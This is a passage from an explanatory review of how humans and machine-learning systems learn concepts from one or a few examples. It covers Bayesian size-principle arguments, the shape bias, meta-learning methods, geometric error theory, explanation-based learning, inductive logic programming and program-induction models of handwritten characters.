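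The formula depends on r covering only rules that fit the dax, which excludes rules that require a square object. A learner might instead know that shape matters in 95% of categories, and that those categories are equally likely to require round or square objects. The dax then rules out half of the rules in which shape matters, which cancels the effect of the size principle. The probability that shape is irrelevant stays at 5%, and the probability that an attribute is irrelevant stays at 95% if it matters in only 5% of categories. In the bags example, too, a single marble gives no evidence about whether its bag is uniform.

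### When one object suggests its own category

Sometimes the example contains a clue about which of its properties matter. Jacob Feldman argued in *The Structure of Perceptual Categories* (1997) that people look for regularities in a single object that would be coincidences if the category didn't require them. Suppose the example is two lines that meet at a right angle. An angle within one degree of 90 would occur once in 90 times if the category allowed any angle between 0 and 180 degrees with equal probability, but every time if the category required a right angle.

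One example can therefore favour "right angle" over "any angle" by 90 to one, while a single red dax favours "red" over "any colour" by only two to one. But an angle within one degree of 73 is just as improbable, and few people would conclude from it that the category requires 73 degrees. Right angles are already special to people, so even the right-angle inference depends on a bias they had before they saw the object.

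Multiple-choice tests can hide such inferences, because the experimenter decides which new objects people may consider. In *One-Shot Generalization in Humans Revealed Through a Drawing Task* (2022), Tiedemann and colleagues avoided this by showing people one unfamiliar shape and asking them to draw other members of its category. The drawings varied far more than copies would, but tended to keep the features that people considered most distinctive. Swapping those features between two shapes could also swap the categories they seemed to belong to.

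In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) asked adults to judge whether "alien figures" built from a few simple parts belonged to a category. In the first experiment, people saw one to three positive examples, then answered yes or no for up to 13 new figures. Across the experiments, they tended to assume that a figure could be rotated, and its parts attached in different places, without leaving the category. When making their own examples, they often chose an orientation or part that would complete a pattern in the examples they had seen. These assumptions allow quite large changes to a figure, so people don't simply accept whatever looks most like the example.

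### Learning more categories than examples

Some researchers have reported experiments in which people can learn more categories than they have examples, and they call this *less-than-one-shot learning*. This is possible because the examples come with much more information than a single positive label.

In *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?* (2022), Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues showed 70 adults two drawings of dinosaurs and told them how closely each was related to three unseen species. One might be 25% Species 1, 50% Species 2 and 25% Species 3, a *soft label* that gives information about all three species at once. The participants then decided which species each new dinosaur was closest to.

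Participants' answers in two rounds with different drawings matched 74% of the time, and people who saw the same percentages agreed with one another 68% of the time. Random answers would agree 33% of the time, so people used the labels in similar ways. But the experiment measured consistency more than accuracy, because the percentages didn't determine a single correct species for every dinosaur.

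Sucholutsky, Zhao and Griffiths reported in *Using Compositionality to Learn Many Categories from Few Examples* (2024) that people could learn 22 categories from four examples. Participants saw four aliens with numerical scores for eight unnamed features, and worked out what the features were, such as the number of arms. They then read descriptions of 18 other types of alien and matched 22 pictures to 22 labels. Those who had seen the scores matched 70% correctly, compared with 40% for those who had only the pictures and descriptions. The four examples taught people what the features were, but the text defined the other 18 categories.

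In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples* (2025), Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues ran a simpler version with yes-or-no labels instead of the scores. They showed people four aliens and eight new words. For each word, an "expert" pointed at the aliens it described, so the others served as negative examples. People worked out 65% of the meanings on average. The researchers count up to 256 concepts learned from four examples, because eight yes-or-no features have 256 combinations, but people learned at most eight separate rules.

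The number of ways to divide the examples limits how many features a learner can distinguish. Each of k examples either has a feature or lacks it, which gives 2^k patterns. A pattern and its opposite divide the examples in the same way, so a learner who doesn't know which value counts as "having" the feature can distinguish at most 2^(k−1) features. This limit is eight for four examples and one for a single example, where the only useful pattern is a single positive label.

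One of the eight words, "yolm", described all four aliens, so it had no negative examples, but 23 of the 48 people who did this part worked out that it referred to the solid tip of the right antenna. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people expected its meaning to be about as complex as those of the other words, rather than just "alien". Mutual exclusivity may also have helped, since the other seven words already covered the other features. This is a rare case of people learning a precise rule from positive examples alone, although the other words gave them a good idea of what kind of rule to look for.

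### Are the biases innate or learned?

Nativists hold that children begin with some of the knowledge that guides word learning. Soja, Carey and Spelke argued that young children distinguish objects from substances, and that this distinction guides what they think a new word means. On this view, a child who learns a word for a solid object applies it to other objects of the same shape because shape is a good sign of what kind of object something is.

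On the learned account, hearing a name comes to draw children's attention to shape because many of the names they have heard apply to things that share a shape. In *Naming in Young Children* (1996), Smith, Jones and Landau argue that this ordinary, involuntary attention is enough to explain the results of these word-learning experiments, without assuming that children reason about kinds.

The training experiments are strong evidence that experience can produce the shape bias. They don't prove that children normally acquire it this way, but this is plausible because everyday experience resembles the training. Most of the first 300 or so nouns children learn name categories organized by shape.

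There is also evidence that children don't start out neutral. Larissa Samuelson (2002) tried to teach one group of young children a shape bias and another a material bias, but only the first group learned the bias it was taught. An innate preference could explain this, but so could the names the children already knew. Kemp and colleagues add that more training might have produced the material bias too. Learning about shape also seems to require a child to perceive it already as a separate property. Smith and colleagues leave this open, because computer simulations suggest that learning categories could teach a learner to separate shape from other properties.

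A bias that appears early isn't necessarily innate, because the child may have learned it quickly. Kemp and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes become confident about categories in general before it knows much about any one of them. If someone draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and 22 of the pairs are mixed in color, the learner can be fairly sure that bags tend to be mixed but still unsure what each bag contains.

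Kemp and colleagues' model doesn't explain all the training results. It predicts that children who played with the shape categories without hearing names would also acquire the shape bias, but they didn't. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that names are crucial. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised that each pair of objects formed a category. An experimenter could test this by telling children that two objects are the same kind of thing without naming them.

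Even a model that learns its biases needs some starting assumptions. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs a prior over α and β, and that someone has to specify which differences are of shape and which are of colour. Given these, four categories of two objects each were enough for the model to learn a shape bias.

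## Networks trained across many tasks

Kemp and colleagues' model learned a shape bias from objects that someone had already described by shape, colour and other attributes. A neural network that starts from pixels has to learn the attributes too. In *meta-learning*, a network trains on many small learning tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Its bias on the new task comes from the earlier tasks.

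### Learning a bias from related tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives conditions under which training across many tasks succeeds. PAC learning takes the hypothesis space as given, whereas Baxter's learner chooses one from a family of hypothesis spaces. Its tasks come from an *environment*, a probability distribution over tasks. For example, an environment might contain every task of the form "tell this character from all the others".

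1. The learner draws n tasks at random from the environment.
2. For each task, it draws a sample of labelled examples.
3. It picks the hypothesis space whose best rules, one per task, make the fewest mistakes on these examples.
4. When a new task arrives from the same environment, the learner considers only the rules in that space.

For handwritten characters, a good space might leave out every rule that depends on a slight rotation, since a slight rotation is irrelevant to every character. A learner with only one task could easily pick a space that suits just that task.

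Baxter bounds both the number of tasks and the number of examples that the learner needs. When the tasks share features computed by a neural network, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to b, a measure of how complex the possible features are. The number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks and a is the number of examples a learner would need if it already had the right features. For example, if a is 10 and b is 1,000, and constant factors are ignored, a learner needs 1,010 examples with one task, 110 per task with 10 tasks, and 20 per task with 100 tasks.

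Training on more tasks never brings the number of examples needed below *a*, so one example is enough only if the right space is very small, as it was when every word named one combination of shape and colour. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a network trained on handwriting and then applied to brain scans.

In computer vision, the idea goes back to work by Li Fei-Fei, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona in 2003. They modeled a category by its parts, including how the parts look, where they are and how much they vary. Because variation can't be learned from one picture, they fitted the model to a few familiar categories with many pictures each, turned the results into a prior for new categories, and updated that prior with as little as one picture.

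### Learning which pictures are alike

Most later methods learn an *embedding*, a mapping of objects to points in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. A *Siamese network* applies the same embedding to two pictures and outputs the probability that they show the same category. In 2015, Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov applied a Siamese network to one-shot learning, training it on pairs labelled "same" or "different". To classify a new picture, they compared it with one example of each class and chose the class with the highest probability.

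Vinyals and colleagues train matching networks directly on the N-way task. The network gives each labelled example a weight, which is larger the closer the example is to the new picture, and scales the weights to add up to 100%. Each class's score is the total weight of its examples.

Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced *prototypical networks* in 2017. Training consists of many short *episodes*, each of which imitates a test.

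1. The researchers pick N categories at random from the training collection, with a few labelled pictures and some further pictures of each.
2. The network embeds the labelled pictures and averages them within each category. The average is the category's *prototype*.
3. The network embeds each further picture and measures its squared distance d to every prototype. The probability of a category is proportional to e^(−d).
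4. Gradient descent changes the embedding to make the correct categories more probable, and the next episode uses different categories.

With one example per category, there is nothing to average, so that example is the category's prototype. Classifying a new item then means finding the nearest example.

Suppose a picture's squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4. The probabilities for the three categories are then 71%, 26% and 4%. If the distances were 101, 102 and 104, the probabilities would be the same, even though the picture would be far from all three categories. Training rewards only differences between distances, so it does not push the distances within a category below any particular number.

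### Learning where to start

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine's *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), also from 2017, keeps the classifier's design and trains its starting weights, θ, so that a few ordinary steps of gradient descent on a new task give a good classifier.

1. In the *inner loop*, the network takes a task's few labelled examples and makes a small step of size α that lowers its loss on them. The new weights are θ − α∇L_train(θ), where ∇L_train(θ) is the gradient of that loss.
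2. The network, with these new weights, classifies other objects from the same task. The loss on these objects, L_val, measures how well the step generalized.
3. In the *outer loop*, the method changes θ to lower L_val(θ − α∇L_train(θ)), summed over many tasks.

The toy world shows how this can produce a bias. With attributes coded as 1 and −1, the logistic regression that started from zero accepted 11 of the 16 objects. Suppose a layer in front of it multiplies each attribute by a number, and the inner loop changes only the logistic regression. If the training tasks use words that follow shape, the outer loop can lower the loss by increasing the number for shape. If that number reaches 2 while the others stay at 1, the dax becomes (2, 1, 1, 1), and its product x·x' with another object is at least 1 if that object is round and at most −1 if it is square. The classifier accepts objects for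 which x·x' is greater than −1, so after one step on one dax it accepts exactly the eight round objects.

The outer loop in this example needs objects that the word doesn't cover, because otherwise a network that accepted everything would do just as well. *Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning* applies this idea to MAML. The inner loop trains only on members, as it will on a new task, while the outer loop tests the result on equal numbers of members and non-members. The non-members come from old tasks, so the new task needs none.

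### A good embedding and a simple classifier

Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues (2020) found that MAML works about as well if the inner loop changes only the last layer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the features, which stay the same from task to task. There are simpler ways to get good features. Yonglong Tian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on all the training categories at once, then fitted a linear classifier to its features for each new task. This beat the best meta-learning methods of the time on the standard tests.

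*Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning* (Galanti, 2026) explains this with *neural collapse*. As a network learns to classify its training categories, the points for each category draw together and the centres of different categories spread apart. If this carries over to new categories, a single example lies near the centre of its category, so classifying by the nearest example works well.

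What these networks learn carries over less well to new kinds of pictures. Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks on general objects and tested them on species of birds. All the methods did worse on the birds than on new general objects, and an ordinary pretrained network with a new last layer did better than the meta-learning methods. One might expect this from Baxter's assumption, since the bird tasks came from a different environment. A method closely adapted to one environment can lose more accuracy when the environment changes.

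### A geometric theory of learning from few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for how often the nearest-prototype method fails. They took a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested it on pairs drawn from 1,000 others, such as coatis and numbats. It classified 92.0% of new pictures correctly with one example of each category and 98.6% with five. The same method did little better than chance with raw pixels or an untrained network.

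The theory treats the pictures of a category as a cloud of points. For categories a and b, it uses these quantities:

- The *radii* R_a and R_b are the typical distances of pictures from the centres of their clouds.
- The *separation* S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- The *dimension* D is roughly the number of independent directions in which pictures of category a vary.
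- The *overlaps* V_a and V_b measure how much each category varies along the line between the centres.

With m examples of each category, the probability of misclassifying a new picture of category a is about H(z), where

z = ½ [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD) + V_b/m + V_a)

and H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. A larger z means fewer errors.

Suppose m is 1, the radii are equal, the centres are one radius apart, and both overlaps are 0.02. Then S is 1 and the term with the radii disappears. The trained network had a dimension of about 35.

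1. The numerator is ½ × 1 = 0.5.
2. The sum under the root is 1/35 + 0.02 + 0.02, or about 0.069, and its root is 0.26.
3. So z is about 1.9, which gives an error of 2.8%.

| Case | Error with one example | Error with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Pictures vary in 12 directions instead of 35 | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Centres half as far apart, with overlaps reduced to match | 26% | 12% |

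With the radius fixed, errors fall when pictures vary in more directions. The distance between two pictures then adds up many small independent differences, which largely average out. This makes distances more predictable, so a picture is less likely to be closer to the wrong example by chance.

The formula is an approximation that works best with several examples. Kishida's student project, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, lists the terms the formula leaves out. With one example, two of these terms could raise the 2.8% in the first row to as much as 5.4%.

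The theory also fits recordings from monkeys. Sorscher and colleagues applied the nearest-prototype method to the activity of 168 neurons in a high-level visual area. With five examples, the method was 84% accurate on artificial grey pictures across 64 categories. AlexNet, an older network, got 80% on these pictures but 94% on new categories from ImageNet, which resemble its training data more closely. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) uses brain scans to compare visual areas in people. Some areas support more accurate classification than others mainly because the centres of their categories are further apart.

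### When one category is wider than the other

The term with the radii matters most when there is only one example. Suppose category a, with radius R_a, is much wider than category b, with radius R_b, and their centres are a distance c apart. A new member of a and the example of a both differ from a's centre, so the squared distance between them is typically 2R_a². The squared distance from the new member to the example of b is typically c² + R_a² + R_b². If R_a² is larger than c² + R_b², the new member is usually closer to the example of b.

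Sorscher and colleagues report lopsided errors with real pictures of two flowers, plumbago and prairie gentian. The network recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. They found similar errors with other simple classifiers, and they attribute them to the difficulty of estimating how variable a category is from a few examples. They suggest that people might avoid the problem by expecting new categories to vary about as much as familiar ones. This expectation would be an overhypothesis about breadth, like the ones children learn about shape.

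With many examples, the average lies close to the true centre and this error shrinks. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, note that the method uses only the estimated centres, even when there are enough examples to estimate the shape of the cloud. This is a weakness with many examples but matters little with one, because the shape can't be estimated from a single example.

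### One-shot results with current vision models

Features have improved a great deal since the first meta-learning papers. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) tested frozen networks, whose weights no longer change, by fitting a logistic regression to their features. They used 11 image collections, including aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images. PE-Core-L was trained on pictures together with text, and DINOv3 on pictures alone.

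| Method | No pictures | One per class | 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L features and class names | 83.8% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| DINOv3 features, no names | – | 62.0% | 86.2% |
| Best earlier published result | – | 76.1% | 86.8% |

On identical features, elaborate methods from earlier papers did no better than this logistic regression, so Tian and colleagues' finding still seems to hold.

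The 87.1% is not what the network learned from one picture, because the names alone gave 83.8%. Bensaid and colleagues work out how many pictures a name is worth. They treat the name as an imprecise measurement of the category's centre, like a picture. If pictures scatter around the centre with variance σ² and names with variance τ², a name is worth κ = σ²/τ² pictures. The best estimate of the centre from n pictures with average x̄ and a name at t is

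(n x̄ + κt)/(n + κ).

They estimate that κ is between four and eight for networks trained to match pictures with text. If it is four, a single picture gets one fifth of the weight and the name gets the rest. Sorscher and colleagues had found something similar with much simpler tools. They derived prototypes from the names of new categories, using a program that represents words as lists of numbers, and got 93.4% right on pairs of categories, slightly more than with one picture of each. But a name helps only if it appeared in the network's training, so a made-up name like "dax" would help very little.

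The categories may not be new to the network either. Large pretraining collections contain pictures of most things a test could include, and Bensaid and colleagues note that this can inflate results. Even so, one picture can be a poor prototype for a category the network was trained on. *ShellfishNet* (2026) tested networks on kinds of shellfish they had already been trained to recognise, using prototypes made from one to 20 pictures. One network's accuracy rose by 26 percentage points over that range. Its features did not change, so the gain came entirely from better prototypes.

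Researchers also use frozen features to outline an object in a new picture, given one picture with the object already marked. *DINO-KNN* (2026) cuts the marked picture into patches, stores DINOv3's features for each, and labels each patch of the new picture by a vote among the most similar stored patches. This task requires yes-or-no decisions about what belongs to the object, but the marked picture also labels the background, so it supplies negative examples as well as positive ones.

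### Deciding where the category ends

Most of these tests only require a network to pick the nearest category. To answer "Is this a dax?", the network also needs a cut-off for how far an object can be from the example and still count as a dax.

With only one category and one example, the cut-off has to come from other categories. An engineer can take many known categories, pick one example of each, and measure its distances to other members and to non-members. The cut-off with the best average balanced accuracy is then used for the new category. Kruspe's "null" class amounts to another fixed rule. Her network centres its points on zero and accepts an object if it is closer to the prototype than to zero.

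The match probability that a Siamese network gives for a pair of pictures depends on how common matching pairs were in training, so a score above 50% doesn't always mean that the pair is more likely than not to match. If half the training pairs matched and only 1% of the pictures in use are members of the concept, a pair that scores 50% has a 1% chance of being a match. It would have to score 99% to have an even chance.

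A single cut-off also fails when categories differ in breadth. Suppose someone uses a word to name one picture of a Dalmatian, and the embedding is excellent. Among 200 test pictures, it puts 10 other Dalmatians at distance 1, 30 other dogs at distance 2, 60 other animals at distance 3 and 100 other things at distance 4. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three cut-offs for three possible meanings of the word.

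| Cut-off | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 63% | 55% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 70% | 87% |
| 3.5 | 76% | 81% | 100% | 86% |

The embedding ranks every member above every non-member for all three meanings, so improving it could not help. If the training categories were an equal mix of the three kinds, the engineer would choose 2.5. That value is right for "dog", but it misses 60 of the 100 other animals if the word means "animal". If the word means "Dalmatian", 30 of the 40 pictures it accepts are wrong.

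A network could instead predict a separate cut-off from each example, but that cut-off would be the same for all three words, as CLEAR's predicted boundary is.

More examples help. In *Visual Concept Learning*, Jia, Abbott and colleagues (2013) gave people and programs five pictures from a category and no negative examples, then asked whether each of 20 more pictures belonged to it. The categories ranged from single kinds, such as Dalmatians, to broad groups such as organisms. Their program first used a classifier to guess what each picture showed. It then applied Bayesian inference with the size principle, using the branches of ImageNet's tree of categories as hypotheses.

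| Method | F1, in % |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest example, simple image features | 35.6 |
| Distance to the nearest example, classifier outputs | 56.1 |
| Bayesian inference from pictures | 67.0 |
| Bayesian inference, with the correct label for each picture | 72.7 |
| People | 75.5 |

Jia and colleagues say that the distance-based methods could not infer how broad a category was. The method they examined most closely behaved much the same whether the examples were five Dalmatians or five different animals. The Bayesian program did better, even though its classifier was weak by current standards and its top label was correct only 41% of the time.

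With one example, the program would have to rely on its prior, which gives a category with |h| kinds of thing a weight of |h|e^(−|h|/200). The size principle divides this weight by |h| for each example, so a single example cancels the first factor and leaves a posterior proportional to e^(−|h|/200). Suppose the tree has 100 kinds of dog and 400 kinds of animal, "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are the only possible meanings, and the classifier makes no mistakes. After one Dalmatian, their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. These depend almost entirely on the number 200, which Jia and colleagues took from earlier work that fitted it to people's answers. After five different breeds, "dog" is more than 1,000 times as probable as "animal", and the exact value of that number matters much less.

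### Training a Bayesian prior into a network

Bayesian models have an explicit prior but need someone to list the hypotheses, while networks need no list but have a bias that is hard to choose. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) combines the two approaches by using a prior to generate the tasks for meta-learning. Its domain has 16 objects with four two-valued attributes, the same size as the toy world.

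1. They took a prior from an earlier Bayesian model by Noah Goodman and colleagues. A small grammar generates logical rules, such as "round and red, or smooth", and tends to produce short ones.
2. They drew 10,000 rules from it. For each rule, they drew up to 20 objects at random, with repeats allowed, and labelled each as a member or a non-member. They also flipped some labels, because the Bayesian model allows for exceptions. At the noisiest setting, this affected 27% of them.
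3. They used MAML to find starting weights from which the network could learn such rules quickly.

They then compared the network with people in a classic experiment, in which learners see nine of the 16 objects sorted into categories A and B, then judge all 16. With random starting weights, the network gave every object a 52% chance of being in A. With the trained starting weights, its answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, nearly as much as the Bayesian model's 98%. For one object not among the nine, people chose A 82% of the time and the network gave A an 84% chance.

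This is good evidence that a network can acquire a chosen prior from tasks alone, at least in a small domain. The experiments used both members and non-members as examples, so they don't test learning from a single dax. The network also learns from its training tasks how examples are generated. The researchers drew objects from the whole domain and then labelled them, so a network that learned this perfectly would not apply the size principle. To teach it the size principle, they would have to draw the training examples from each concept's members.

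## Concepts as programs and explanations

Marinescu and colleagues generated their training tasks from a grammar of short logical rules, but the network they trained doesn't output the rule it has learned. A learner can instead build explicit rules from ready-made parts, or *primitives*, such as "round", "red" and "and". The choice of primitives is an inductive bias, as the comparison of red with rue showed. When such a learner succeeds from one example, its success is partly due to that choice.

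### Proving that the example belongs

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe a method that generalises from one example by first proving that the example belongs to the concept. In a simplified version of one of their cases, a learner that must recognise cups starts with a theory of what cups are for: a cup is stable, people can lift it, and it holds liquid. Under this theory, things with flat bottoms are stable, people can lift light things with handles, and things with an upward-facing hollow hold liquid. Someone then shows the learner a red cup that belongs to a neighbour. The proof that it is a cup relies on its bottom, weight, handle and hollow, but not on its colour or owner, so the learner leaves colour and owner out of its general rule for cups.

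Their fully worked case is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another. The learner starts with four things:

- **A definition of the concept.** It is safe to put x on y if y isn't fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- **One positive example.** A red box stands on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
- **A theory of the domain.** Weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
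- **An *operationality criterion*.** The finished rule may use only features that describe the examples, such as volume and density, or simple tests such as "less than".

The method then has two steps.

1. *Explain.* The box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe.
2. *Generalize.* The learner replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables, then works backwards through the proof to find conditions under which every step still holds. The result is that x can safely go on y if y is an end table and x's volume times its density is less than 5.

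This rule leaves out part of the concept, such as sturdy desks, because the proof for this example never used the part of the definition about fragility. If the theory is correct, the rule accepts no unsafe stacks but misses some safe ones. But the default weight could easily be wrong. For example, the rule would accept a box that weighs 4 on a flimsy end table that weighs 2.

The learner could have derived the same rule without seeing the box, since the definition and the theory already implied it. Mitchell and colleagues accept this and say that without the operationality criterion "there would be nothing to learn". They reply that someone has to use the definition for a task. A robot can measure volume and density, but it can't directly observe that a stack is safe. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but a beginner who knows the rules can't recognise one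 at a glance. The example also shows the learner which of many possible proofs is worth turning into a rule.

This reply is convincing, but it addresses a different problem from learning what "dax" means. If the learner already knew that a dax is something that rolls and shows up against grass, that round things roll, and that red things show up against grass, it could derive exactly "round and red" from one dax. Someone who hears "dax" for the first time has no such definition, so there is nothing to prove. In his 1980 report, Mitchell asked which assumption would make a learner's answer follow logically from its examples. In explanation-based learning, the designer writes that assumption down in advance. Other people can then check and correct it, which is much harder with the bias of a trained network.

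### Writing a program for "alice" and "ECILA"

In *inductive logic programming*, the learner gets examples and a library of known relations, and combines the relations into a program that fits the examples. It doesn't need a definition of the concept. Muggleton built one such system, DeepLog, and tested it on an IQ-test-style question: if "alice" goes with "ECILA", what goes with "bert"? Most people would say "TREB", although the example also fits a rule that gives "ECILA" for every word.

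DeepLog's library contains 62 basic relations on subjects including letters, lists, numbers, positions in space, chess and family ties. The system finds its program in two stages.

1. It looks for the shortest chain of library relations that leads from "alice" to "ECILA". This chain has 17 steps. It starts an empty list, then takes each of the five letters off the front of the word, capitalises it and puts it on the front of the new list. The last step returns the list.
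2. It looks for the smallest program that can produce the result. Writing out the chain one step at a time takes 16 rules. DeepLog repeatedly narrows the range of possible sizes until it finds a program with five rules, one of which sends the program back to an earlier rule to deal with the next letter. At each stage of this search, it tries more specific programs before more general ones.

The 16-rule program would turn "clara" into "ARALC" but fail on "bert", because it always processes five letters. The five-rule program works for words of any length, so here the preference for short programs produces the generalization. The preference for specific programs guards against the opposite mistake of choosing a short program that accepts almost any pair of words.

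The search took less than a second on a laptop and used only four of the 62 relations. One of them capitalises a letter, but DeepLog had to build the step that reverses a word from operations that move letters between lists. It therefore did more than choose an answer from its library, but Muggleton had developed that library while working on 57 problems. He also assumes that it contains every relation the program needs and that the example has no errors. If nothing in the library could capitalise a letter, no program would fit the example.

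The example also narrows the possibilities much more here than a single dax does, since the label "dax" only halves the number of possible concepts. The library allows about 3 × 10^30 chains of 17 relations. Many of them make no sense for words, and very few of the rest could turn "alice" into "ECILA". Some pairs of words are less informative. Capitalising alone would turn "a" into "A" and "anna" into "ANNA", so neither pair would give the learner a reason to reverse anything.

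In another experiment, the example was a route from one position on the 16th floor of a building to the exit on the first floor. The shortest chain had 23 moves, such as "go west until something blocks the way" and "go down one floor". DeepLog found a seven-rule program that reaches the exit from three different positions on any floor. Generalizing from one route was easier because all floors except the first have the same layout.

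Muggleton gives an expected accuracy of more than 99.94% for the word program. He derives this figure from his error bound, but a program that recognised only its example could also satisfy that bound. The word program itself is better evidence, because anyone can read it and see what it would do with a new word.

He also suggests that a system could add the concepts it learns to its library, which should make later searches shorter. This would change the system's answers as well as its speed. For example, the toy learner multiplies a rule's weight by 1/4 for each attribute the rule mentions and applies the size principle to one dax. It gives each of the four objects that differ from the dax in one attribute a 67% chance of being a dax, so it accepts all four. If it had already stored "round and red" as a single word, every rule that requires both values would be one word shorter, and its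 weight would quadruple.

| New object | Chance of being a dax, original library | Chance with a word for "round and red" |
|---|---|---|
| Round, red, rough, small | 67% | 67% |
| Round, red, smooth, large | 67% | 67% |
| Round, blue, smooth, small | 67% | 50% |
| Square, red, smooth, small | 67% | 50% |

If "dax" means "round and red", the stored word keeps the learner from wrongly accepting the last two objects. But if "dax" means only "round", the stored word makes the learner wrongly reject the round, blue object. A growing library helps only when new concepts tend to reuse the parts of old ones.

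### Asking a person for the missing part

Some rules need a condition that doesn't appear in the description of the example. Das, Ramanan and colleagues (2019), in *One-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance*, describe an L-shape built from blocks in the computer game Minecraft. The example is five blocks high and four wide, and its description mentions a row of four blocks with a tower of four on top. To cover L-shapes of other sizes, the rule must require the tower to be one block shorter than the whole shape. The description gives both heights but not the relation between them, so an ordinary logic-programming system leaves that condition out.

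Their system picks possible conditions and asks a person which is more useful. For the L-shape, it might offer "the tower is one block shorter than the whole" and "the tower is shorter than the whole". The person would choose the first, which implies the second. The system also prefers rules that keep the plan for building the example close to the original plan. It measures closeness by how much better the two plans compress together than separately.

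They tested it on ten concepts in each of three domains. *Precision* is the share of accepted objects that really are members.

| Domain | Precision without advice | Precision with the full system | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft structures | 35% | 85% | 5.5 |
| Assembling machines | 20% | 65% | 16.5 |
| Chemical compounds | 45% | 61.5% | 13.1 |

A longer version of the work, *Few-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* (Das, Ramanan and colleagues, 2020), tested the two additions separately on the Minecraft structures. With few examples, the advice improved the results, while the new way of scoring rules made little difference until there were more examples. So most of the one-example gain probably came from the advice.

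Precision doesn't measure how many members a rule misses, so a rule that accepted only its example would have perfect precision. The improvement is large, but these systems get more information than a single example provides. When a person chooses between two conditions, the choice rules out whole families of concepts, whereas one more labelled object might rule out only a few.

### Characters as sequences of pen strokes

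A program can also describe how to make members of a concept. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwritten characters. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with the finished pictures and recordings of the pen movements.

*Bayesian program learning* represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the short movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, because the model adds random variation to the movements, their size and position, and the ink. The model learned which movements are common, and how much drawings of the same character vary, from 30 alphabets that didn't appear in the tests.

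Given one picture of a new character, the model recognises others as follows.

1. It searches for the programs most likely to have produced the picture, taking into account how common their parts are.
2. It adjusts each program to fit a second picture, with a penalty for changes that are unusual between drawings of one character.
3. It calculates the probability of the second picture given the first. This is high if at least one program explains both pictures well.

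In the main test, people and programs saw one picture of a new character and had to pick that character out of 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Lake and colleagues also retrained two of the programs on only five alphabets, using two different sets of five.

| Learner | Errors in the main test | Errors after training on five alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Program model | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
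| People (40 participants) | 4.5% | – |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | – |
| Program model without learned variation between drawings | 11.0% | – |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Program model limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | – |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | – |
| Direct comparison of the pictures' shapes | 38.8% | – |

Removing either the learned variation or the ability to combine strokes more than tripled the model's errors. The five-alphabet results are the best evidence for supplying structure by hand. Lake and colleagues built into the model the fact that characters consist of strokes that start when the pen touches the paper and end when it lifts. The convolutional network had to learn about characters from pictures, and its performance dropped much more when it had fewer of them. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the program model also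 learned from recorded pen movements.

The model can both recognise and draw characters. When judges had to tell its new drawings of a character from people's, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 65% when the model couldn't combine strokes and 80% when it lacked the learned variation. When the model had to invent new characters in the style of an alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. A network that only compares pictures can't do either of these drawing tasks.

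However, in the recognition test the learner picks the best match from 20 characters, so it never has to decide whether that match is good enough. The error rate also depends on the number of alternatives. If each wrong character had the same independent chance of beating the right one, a learner that was right 96.7% of the time against 19 alternatives would be right only 17% of the time against 999. Real characters aren't independent, so the actual fall would probably be smaller, but the 3.3% error rate still wouldn't apply to an open search.

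The program model could in principle decide whether a new picture shows the same character as the example, because it can also estimate how probable a picture is when the character is unknown. Suppose the new picture is 1,000 times as probable if it shows the same character as if it shows a different one. If one picture in 100 is a match, the odds in favour of a match are about ten to one. But none of Lake and colleagues' five tasks required this decision, so their results don't show how accurate the model would be.

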